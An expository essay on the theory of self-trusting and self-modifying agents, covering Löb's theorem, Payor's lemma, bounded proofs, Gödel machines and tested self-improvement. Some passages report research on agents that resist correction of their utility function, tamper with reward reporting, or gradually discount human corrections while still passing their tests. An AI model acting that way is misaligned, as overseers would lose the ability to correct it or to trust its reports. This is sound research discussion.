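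The weakening series avoids the paradox because it ends. An agent with no theory left to trust cannot rely on a later agent's proof, so it presses the button itself. Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox because T_κ is true for every κ, so it cannot prove that a later agent will press the button within κ steps, which would be false for κ = 0.

A finite horizon helps in the same way. If Agent 100 is the last, it has no later agent to rely on, so it presses the button. Agent 99 can then wait, and its belief that someone will press the button is correct.

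Using probabilities is not enough by itself. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces proofs with an oracle that gives consistent answers about the behaviour of programs that may themselves consult it. Each agent must press the button if the chance that a later agent presses it is less than 1. If the chance that Agent n or a later agent presses were less than 1, the chance that a later agent presses would be too, so Agent n would press, a contradiction. The oracle's answers must therefore imply that someone is certain to press the button, but they remain consistent if nobody does.

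It is unclear how much this matters outside infinite problems, and one reader of the post found the paradox hard to take seriously for this reason. As this reader understood their 2015 report on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Soares think a human can see at once, even with unlimited time, that waiting will never get the button pressed, so a theory that misses this has not captured human reasoning. One proposed solution is to let sufficiently late actions have only a small effect on the agent's utility. But this would commit the agent to thinking that, for some large number of years, a flourishing civilisation that lasts that long and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

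### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem can help agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before playing. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does. Let x be the statement that both cooperate. Then □x → x is provable, so x is provable by Löb's theorem. Both programs therefore cooperate, even if their code differs in other respects, and neither would cooperate with a program that defects.

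Payor found another way to reach cooperation. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states the lemma like this:

> If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof uses only two of Löb's three properties: every theorem is provably provable, and if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then so is B.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), since this is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by applying both properties to line 1.
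3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), because line 4 is a theorem.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. If each member cooperates when given a proof that the group is trustworthy, the assumption in line 3 holds, and the group cooperates.

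Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so in PA the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem could not. Its advantage is that it works without a specially constructed self-referential sentence like L and without the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch's 2023 post on the group result, puts the proof of cooperation at about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that has to prove Löb's theorem first.

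Payor also finds it a better model of choice, because players cooperate when they can prove that the others would cooperate if they did, rather than when they can prove that the others will, as in the older approach. A reader's comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the related point that an agent that brings about whatever it proves will happen can cause a terrible outcome just by being disposed to go along with it.

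Some researchers hope Payor's Lemma will also work for agents that use probabilities. Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski conjectures that some version of the lemma holds in many such theories, though he calls his own theorem very limited evidence for this. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* gives a proof for one such logic, but its author now stands by only "some of the core intuitions".

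### Proofs or probabilities

Demski has lost interest in proof-based tiling. He thinks theorems about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and rest on less suspicious constructions. He also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than acting only on proofs. He would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these tile under reasonable assumptions, than require a proof that each action is safe. He would then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, though he prefers Payor's lemma to Löb's theorem.

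A reader of Payor's tiling post suggested a compromise: letting each generation have a small chance of going wrong, as long as these chances shrink fast enough. If the chances were 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 2,000, then 1 in 4,000 and so on, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 500, however long the chain became.

Payor accepts that realistic cases may call for high probability rather than certainty, but he asks why anyone should trust the probabilities. A proof that a successor is very unlikely to fail is only as reliable as the probability distribution it uses. He thinks logical inductors come closest to an answer, but as he understands them, their guarantees still allow a finite number of bad judgements, one of which could be about safety. He expects that whatever works with probabilities can also be made to work in logic, though he says some pieces are missing.

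Amin makes a practical case for proofs, arguing that progress in software verification and large language models makes it worth revisiting systems that require a proof for each change they make to themselves. This doesn't conflict with Demski's view, because such a system can keep its proof checker fixed.

Proof-based tiling also relies on an assumption that the agent cannot check. Payor's program is safe only if its theory proves nothing false, and the agents based on ZFC are safe only if ZFC is consistent. Mathematicians have far more experience with these assumptions than with any probability distribution over the behaviour of future programs, which is a reason to prefer a proof where one is available. When an agent must act on a weather forecast, a proof of safety will often not exist, and in those cases Demski's approach has the advantage.

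## What changes when proofs must be short

The repairs so far put no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has a proof budget, the greatest length of proof it may search for or accept. If B accepts only proofs of up to n symbols, A needs to show only that whatever T proves within n symbols is true, rather than that everything T proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of this for a fixed n, and in theories such as PA one always exists, but its length is the difficulty.

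### Consistency up to a given length

In the simplest case, let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, it proves Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on, although by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n. One way to prove Con(n) for a particular n is to check every string of up to n symbols and confirm that none of them proves a contradiction. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, so this proof of Con(100) would be far too long to write out.

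As Pudlák recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that every proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some positive constant. If ε were ½, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols. This is long compared with the sentence being proved, since Con(n) has only about log n symbols.

Friedman's argument is a version of Gödel's with a limit on proof length. It uses a sentence D that is equivalent to "D has no proof of at most n symbols". If D had such a proof, D would be false, and T could prove that by checking the proof, so T would be inconsistent. So D is true, and any proof of it has more than n symbols. But T can derive D in a few steps from the statement that T is consistent up to a somewhat greater length, so that statement cannot have a very short proof either. Gödel's second theorem follows from this bound.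 If T proved Con(n) for all n at once, it could prove any particular case by substituting the number, which takes about log n symbols. For large n, that is less than Friedman's minimum.

Friedman also asked whether proofs whose length is polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, would be enough for T. Pudlák showed in 1986 that they are, for a wide class of theories that includes PA and the standard set theory ZF. The natural way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. T cannot do this for all its sentences, because it cannot define truth for all of them. But a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those.

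The bounds are closer together if proofs may name an object with some property and then use the name without repeating the property. For suitable theories with finitely many axioms, the shortest proof of Con(n) then has length between n/(log n)² and n, up to constant factors.

### The price of approving a successor

Beyond consistency, A needs to show that for every action b, if T proves "b is safe" within n symbols, then b is safe. A can also show this with Pudlák's method, which proves that every line of a short proof is true. So A can approve B with a proof whose length is polynomial in n.

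A can't prove its claim about B with a much shorter proof. Suppose T has a short proof that keeping the gates shut in a flood is unsafe. A's claim then implies that T has no proof within n symbols that keeping them shut is safe. Any contradiction in T would yield such a proof in a few more steps, so A has in effect proved that T is consistent up to nearly n symbols. Friedman's minimum therefore applies to the proof A needs to approve B.

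The price also depends on which theory B uses:

| B's theory | Length of the shortest proof in T that B's theory has no contradiction within n symbols |
|---|---|
| A weaker theory that T proves consistent | about log n |
| T itself | at least n^ε, and for PA at most a polynomial in n |
| A stronger theory that proves T consistent | more than any polynomial in n, if Pudlák's conjecture is right |

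Short proofs suffice in the series of weakening theories, where PA₅ approves PA₄ whatever its budget. A proof of Pudlák's conjecture for stronger theories would show that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard to find. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) observes that, if the conjecture is right, any proof one could show a person who trusts only the weaker theory would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Some stronger theories still have short consistency proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) adds to PA a weakened statement of PA's own consistency, which PA cannot prove, and shows that PA still has polynomial-length proofs that the enlarged theory is consistent up to n symbols.

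For a chain of successors that all use T, the exact polynomial matters a great deal, because B's budget has to cover the proofs B accepts when it installs its own successors. Suppose that approving a program with budget n takes n² symbols. A program with a budget of 10¹⁶ symbols can then approve a successor with a budget of at most 10⁸, and after four handovers the budget is down to 10. If approval takes 2n symbols, the budget only halves each time, and more than 6 × 10¹⁴ symbols remain after four handovers. If approval takes no more than n symbols, the budget never has to shrink.

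More computing time may increase B's proof-length budget only slightly. If B searches through all strings in order and its alphabet has 60 symbols, sixty times as much time lets it search for proofs just one symbol longer. The extra time increases the budget far more if somebody else supplies the proofs and B only has to check them.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Since A can approve B for each fixed n, it may seem that Löb's theorem no longer matters. But Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved that it has a counterpart for limited proofs. Here φ(k) is a statement about a number k, such as "the program with budget k cooperates":

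> Suppose T proves that, for every k above some number k₁, if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true. Then, for every k above some number k₂, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Critch's more general version lets the limit in the condition be a function of k that grows fast enough. The proof follows Löb's, but uses a much smaller length ℓ alongside k, say ℓ = (log k)². Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if L has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then φ(k)".

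1. Suppose L has a proof of at most ℓ symbols. T can check that proof, and so prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of φ(k). Because ℓ is so much smaller than k, the whole proof fits within k symbols when k is large.
2. By the condition of the theorem, φ(k) is then true. So if L has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, φ(k) is true. This is exactly what L asserts, so T has proved L.
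3. The argument so far is a single proof that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k means writing that number down, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, the resulting proof of L therefore has fewer than ℓ symbols.
4. So the supposition in step 1 is correct, and φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Critch assumes that the proof system can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and allow abbreviations in proofs. He also assumes that it can verify a proof of length ℓ, as in step 1, with a proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of ℓ.

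Duclaux and colleagues don't need to assume any of these, because they work with one specific system: PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1. PA can already express every computable function, and binary notation keeps the numbers short. Their proof doesn't use abbreviations. They prove that the work of verification is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, rather than assuming that it is small. This is much weaker than Critch's assumption, but it is enough because they only need to verify very short proofs. Lean has checked all of this, in a development of about 159,000 lines, most of which Anthropic's Claude models wrote.

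Neither version gives a value for the threshold k₂, and the proof may need a huge one. Even if ℓ were only log k, a verification overhead of ℓ¹⁶ would exceed k until k reached about 10³². The true threshold could be far lower. Levine lists its size as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, then using a computer to find the smallest k at which they cooperate.

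The theorem is compatible with Pudlák's polynomial proofs because it applies only when one proof covers every large k. Pudlák's method gives a separate proof for each budget, and these proofs get longer as the budget grows. If A had a single argument for trusting B at every budget, then for every large k, T would prove within k symbols that each action is safe, including actions that flood the dam.

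### Two programs that cooperate on a proof

The theorem can also be useful. Barasz and colleagues' programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate if they can prove that the other player will, but they may search forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that always stops, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). DUPOC(k) reads its opponent's source code and checks all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order. It cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC(k), and defects otherwise.

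When DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is above the bounded theorem's threshold, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let φ(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. This follows from the code, and T can prove it for every k at once, which is the condition of the bounded theorem. So above the threshold, φ(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols, and both copies find it.

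When k is too small, no such proof fits and both copies defect. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so both copies must defect if k is smaller than the length of φ(k). Defecting is not a mistake in that case, since φ(k) is false. Even with a small k, an opponent can't exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and whatever the system proves is true.

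The default action makes a big difference. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates and does badly, because even this obvious fact takes more than ten characters to prove. CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects. Two copies of CUPOD cooperate with each other if their budget is tiny, but if it is large enough they defect, by the same reasoning that makes two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

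Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD with the same budget. Duclaux and colleagues settle this for their system by swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, which gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the budget.

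These results are easy to get wrong. One program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. A proof that the program will defect would also prove the conditional, since the "if" part would be false, so the program would defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, an earlier blog post on agents of this kind, Critch concludes that unlimited computing power does not cause their strange behaviour.

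### Can an agent afford to trust its equal?

Proving that DUPOC cooperates with itself takes little computation, because a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate. A cannot establish trust in B this way, because the dam can overflow regardless of what T proves. A instead has to prove that B's search will fail to find a proof of something false.

Duclaux and colleagues show that proving what a program with a bounded proof search will do can take a longer proof than the search allows. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. The program therefore defects, but there is no proof within k symbols that it will.

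The problem also affects DUPOC. Suppose its opponent cooperates unless it finds a proof that it is facing CUPOD. The opponent finds no such proof against DUPOC, so it cooperates. To discover this, DUPOC(k) has to prove within k symbols that a search of k symbols fails. DUPOC cooperates if it finds that proof and otherwise defects against a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC can find the proof, then their system proves its own consistency up to about k symbols in a proof of about k symbols. They call the question of whether such a short consistency proof exists the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know it is open.

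A faces the same question about an exact copy of itself. If both have a budget of n symbols, A can approve the copy only if T can prove, in about n symbols, that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than about n symbols. Friedman's lower bound of n^ε leaves room for a proof this short, but Pudlák's polynomial upper bound is too loose to guarantee that one exists.

With a limit on proof length, A can therefore overcome the Löbian obstacle for a successor with a known, fixed budget, if A's own computation budget is large enough. The limit does not help if B may raise its budget later, or if A wants to approve a line of successors whose budgets grow without end. A would then have to show that T's proofs are reliable at every length, and by Löb's theorem it cannot.

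## Programs that rewrite themselves

So far, A has only judged successors that someone else proposed. The Gödel machine, from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), searches for successors itself and can also replace its own search procedure.

### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. If the reservoir program were a Gödel machine, its problem solver would be the rule that currently sets the gates, and its proof searcher would look for better rules in the background.

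The proofs start from axioms that the machine stores in its initial software. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next;
- the rewards, including what each computation costs;
- whatever the designers know about how the environment responds;
- the machine's own initial code, which it can contain for the same reason that a quine can print itself;
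- the utility, which is normally the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

The hardware also keeps a clock that counts the steps, which the software can read but not change.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "add axiom n" or "apply this rule to these two lines", so they cannot write an invalid step. One instruction turns part of the current memory into a time-stamped theorem, for example that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This lets the machine's proofs use what it has observed. The machine can also run a program and record the output, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program does.

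Shorter proof-writing programs get more of the search time. If there are 20 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions gets about one part in 20¹⁰, or roughly 10¹³. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search takes over 300,000 years to find it. Schmidhuber treats this factor as a constant because it does not depend on how hard the problem is. The machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, unlike Marcus Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems, whose searcher never changes, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof that allows the replacement.

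The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem, which has the form

> utility of switching to the new program at step t > utility of not switching at step t.

The machine checks that step t is still far enough ahead, waits for it, and hands control to the new program. The new program may then overwrite everything except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock. The theorem must specify a time because checking and switching take time, and a change that is worth making now may not be worth making later. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and work out the details on the way.

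### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. Not switching means continuing to search, so the utility of not switching accounts for any better program the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those programs were better, the target theorem would be false. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because the utility of the first switch includes the effects of all the switches it leads to.

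This argument requires the target theorem to be true, which consistency alone does not guarantee. A consistent theory can prove false statements, and the machine's axioms about its hardware and surroundings could be wrong.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber accepts that it will ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, but replies that humans cannot do much without a proof either. But people adopt many improvements because they worked in trials. To do the same, the machine would need axioms that let it use trial results to prove claims about expected utility.

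Target theorems are also harder to prove than they look. Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A new program would take 1,000 steps to install and then earn 2 units per step, for a total of 1,998,000. This is almost twice what the present gate rule would earn, but it is not enough to give a target theorem, because if the machine carries on, its searcher might soon find a program that earns 3 units per step. The machine has to prove that carrying on is worth less than 1,998,000, which requires it to reason about its own future proofs.

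### The Löbian obstacle inside the machine

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a version of their two-part agent, in which a simple checker takes a default action unless it receives a valid proof. The Gödel machine's default is to remain a Gödel machine. They argue that this causes problems on both sides of the target theorem.

One problem is the Löbian obstacle, which stops the machine from approving another Gödel machine that uses the same theory.

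The other problem arises even if the new program is simple and easy to verify. If the machine keeps its current program, it will act on whatever its searcher proves. If its theory were inconsistent, the searcher could prove that the machine should switch to any program, and by luck this might be the best possible one. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule this out. It therefore rejects a program that would double its earnings, because a faulty proof might later lead it to an even better one.

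The same doubt applies to one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the small overhead. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the proofs lead to good switches, and in an inconsistent theory they might lead to terrible ones.

Some target theorems avoid this difficulty. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine is in a long set-up phase that earns no reward, but it could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Even if its theory were inconsistent, nothing else it did could earn more than the maximum, so it can still prove that it should start pressing now.

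Schmidhuber last revised his paper in 2006, before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares have a partial solution for their own agents. It uses an infinite sequence of true theories, each of which proves that the next is right about statements of one kind: that something holds for every number, where a calculation can check each case. Comparisons of expected utility can take this form if rewards in the distant future count for little. An agent can then approve any number of rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares could not extend the method to the Gödel machine.

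Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that agents don't need theories about infinitely many numbers. He estimates that the universe has at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. In a theory about a finite list of objects, "every object has this property" means that the first object has it, the second has it, and so on to the end of the list. Such a theory is consistent, and in principle a program can decide every statement in it by checking each case. Hibbard argues that Gödel's theorem therefore does not apply, and so neither does the Löbian obstacle.

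Hibbard seems right that the theorem's conditions fail, but A also needs a proof short enough to find. Searching every proof that could fit in B's memory would take far too long. Hibbard acknowledges that agents may lack the resources to settle some statements, but he considers this a different kind of problem. The result for A may be the same, as it was with a fixed proof budget, because A may lack the resources to find a proof that B is safe even though one exists.

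### No checker approves all and only improvements

A might do better with a checker that isn't restricted to proofs in one theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, from October 2026, shows that no program can do this job perfectly. It gives a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when it receives the input 0, and a score of 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. A checker V reads an old program p and a new program q, and always answers yes or no. V is sound if it approves q only when q has a higher score than p, and complete if it approves every such q. No V is both:

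1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on p and q itself. It outputs 0 if V approves q and 1 if V rejects q.
3. If V approves q, then q scores 0, and V has approved something that is not an improvement.
4. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, and V has rejected an improvement.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. It closely resembles Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can decide a non-trivial property of what other programs compute. The newer paper's main contribution is applying this to self-improvement. It also shows that the task remains impossible even if the checker only has to find one improvement in any list of candidates that contains one.

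Letting V toss coins doesn't help. If V always stops and is wrong with probability at most 1/3, another program can go through all the possible coin tosses and give the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Keeping V's code secret makes q harder to write, but there is still a q that V gets wrong.

Several kinds of partial checker remain possible:

| Checker | Approves only improvements? | Approves every improvement? |
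|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | yes | no |
| Approves everything | no | yes |
| Requires a proof of improvement | yes, if the theory proves only truths | no |
| Runs both programs for T steps and compares the results | yes, by the score within T steps | yes, by the score within T steps |

The Gödel machine belongs in the third row, and any checker of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could go through every proof and list all the pairs the checker would approve. But no program can list all the true improvements, because it would have to recognise every old program that never outputs 1. If the checker missed only finitely many pairs, a programmer could add them to the first program by hand, and it would then list every true improvement.

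The time limit in the last row defeats the program q from the proof. The checker runs q for up to T steps, so if q runs the checker, q needs more than T steps and scores 0. But the score within T steps is only a substitute for the score that matters, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program does all of them correctly but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough to finish one of the slow tasks within the limit but unable to do another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks that the program can do has fallen from 10 to 5. The checker approves every update, even though none was designed to fool it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

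### What rewriting cannot add

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes another limit on self-modification. However a program revises itself, any resulting procedure that always gives an answer decides a yes-or-no problem that some fixed program could decide with the same resources, given unlimited time and memory. Those resources may include an outside source of answers. The limit holds even if the program rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting, because a fixed program could work out all the revisions and then run the result. A Gödel machine on an ordinary computer with no outside help will therefore never become a program that can tell whether any given program eventually stops.

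As Lu points out, this does not limit improvement in practice. The class does not depend on running time, so a rewrite that shortens a calculation from a thousand years to a minute leaves the class unchanged. New resources can enlarge the class, but a fixed file of training data cannot by itself, because the program could have contained the file from the start.

Lu also asks when a program that learns from a teacher can safely do without one. In one example, the teacher's rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the sum is odd. The rule actually uses the last two digits, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers but is wrong about 1. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would settle the rule for every number. The learner can be sure of this only because it knows what form the rule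 takes. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract from arbitrary programs the knowledge needed for such a guarantee.

### Self-modification by imperfect agents

An agent that can rewrite itself might also change its standard of improvement. Schmidhuber's machine may replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show what can happen without such a rule. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of judging the future:

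- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives everything the highest score.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future actions as if its policy could not change. It is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

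Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. The hedonistic agent will use the bug. The realistic agent won't, because its later self would have no reason to win games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal under the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

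The theorem does not stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. It also does not help if the original utility function is wrong, because the agent will resist attempts to correct it. The agent may also switch off its own exploration if trying new things lowers its expected utility.

The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption. Their agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and it discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. The most it can earn in total is then 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that its choices at the start, including its choice of later policies, cost it at most ε. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ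 at the start, so the expected loss at step t can be as large as

> ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10. Measured from step 1, it can lose up to 0.01. This rises to about 0.1 from step 23 and about 1 from step 45, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything. An agent with the same margin of error that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.01, measured from any step.

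Errors of knowledge don't compound in this way. With the same γ, an agent that optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2, however long it runs. If its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 instead, it loses at most about 1.65. Such an agent has no reason to adopt a successor that optimises less well, because it would judge the successor to be worse even with its mistaken beliefs.

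These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. Measured by the agent's own discounted utility, the loss never exceeds ε. The result matters most if the designers care about the distant future and discount it only to make the calculations manageable.

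An agent can also get better at its task in a way that makes it worse at learning. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) calls this the utility–learning tension. Suppose the reservoir program predicts water levels from records of 20 storms. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will probably miss most of the records slightly. A curve with 20 adjustable numbers can pass through all of them, but it could fit any 20 records, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next storm well. A program that judges its own changes by how well they fit the records will choose the curve.

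In statistics, the capacity of a family of models is the range of patterns it can fit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) state in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning from any source of data only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole family of models that its rule for accepting changes could lead it to. This standard is demanding, since models without such a guarantee often predict well in practice.

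The same three researchers worry that a system could pass its tests while human corrections have less and less effect on it. For instance, it might gradually give corrections less weight while continuing to learn from task rewards. They support this concern with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have shown the effect in deployed systems.

### Replacing proof with tests

Schmidhuber had built self-modifying learners before he proposed the Gödel machine. They used the success-story algorithm, which occasionally reviews the learner's changes to itself and undoes those that have not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but recent systems have gone back to testing their changes.

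Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. It starts with an archive of one agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent rewrite part of its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because its descendants may be better. The underlying language model stays the same. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

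Searches of this kind usually favour agents with high scores. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues point out that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Suppose one agent scores 40 and its descendants score 41 and 42, while another scores 35 and its descendants score 45 and 50. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second, because it ranks agents by the combined results of their descendants. It outperformed earlier methods on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot in less time. The agent it developed on SWE-bench Verified also beat SWE-agent, a leading open-source agent designed by people, on the related SWE-bench Lite when both used GPT-5 mini. This is some evidence that the gains extend beyond the tasks used in the search.

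Both systems drop the requirement to prove, before each change, that making it is better than continuing to search. They can therefore adopt improvements that nobody can prove, but Schmidhuber's optimality theorem no longer applies to them. Wang, Piękos and colleagues show that a machine with access to the true value of their measure for every agent could act as a Gödel machine. Their system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested so far.

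Testing can also miss the kind of decline in the ten-task example, where every update raised the measured score while the program lost abilities that the tests did not measure. An archive of old agents makes such a loss easier to reverse, but only if someone runs a test that reveals it.

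## Deciding how long to think

A Gödel machine cannot switch to a new program until it has proved that switching now is better than searching further. A program making an ordinary decision faces a similar choice between acting now and comparing its options further. The reservoir program A, for example, has one minute for each decision but can act sooner. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop.

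### The value of one more step

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a measure of whether a computation is worth doing: the expected improvement in the final choice, minus the cost of the computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies their theory to training language models, describes an agent with beliefs b that can carry out a computation c and so arrive at new beliefs b′. If the agent acts straight after the computation, its value is

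> VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c).

Here U(a | b) is the expected utility of act a given beliefs b, maxₐ selects the best act, and E averages over the beliefs that c might lead to. The agent keeps carrying out the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, and then it acts.

Suppose A has two gate settings to choose from, both safe for the dam. The steady setting produces electricity worth 5. The risky setting produces electricity worth either 12 or nothing, depending on how the water flows through a network of channels. A has all the data it needs to calculate the flow but has not done the calculation, so it gives each outcome a chance of one half. If it acts now, it should choose the risky setting, which is worth 6 on average. If it does the calculation first, it will choose the risky setting when that yields 12 and the steady one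 otherwise, for an average of (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5. A should therefore do the calculation if it costs less than the 2.5 it adds to the average. If the steady setting were worth 12, the calculation would be worth nothing, because no result could improve on A's choice.

By this measure, a free computation can never make the agent worse off, but this is doubtful when the agent must choose how long to think before fixing a policy.

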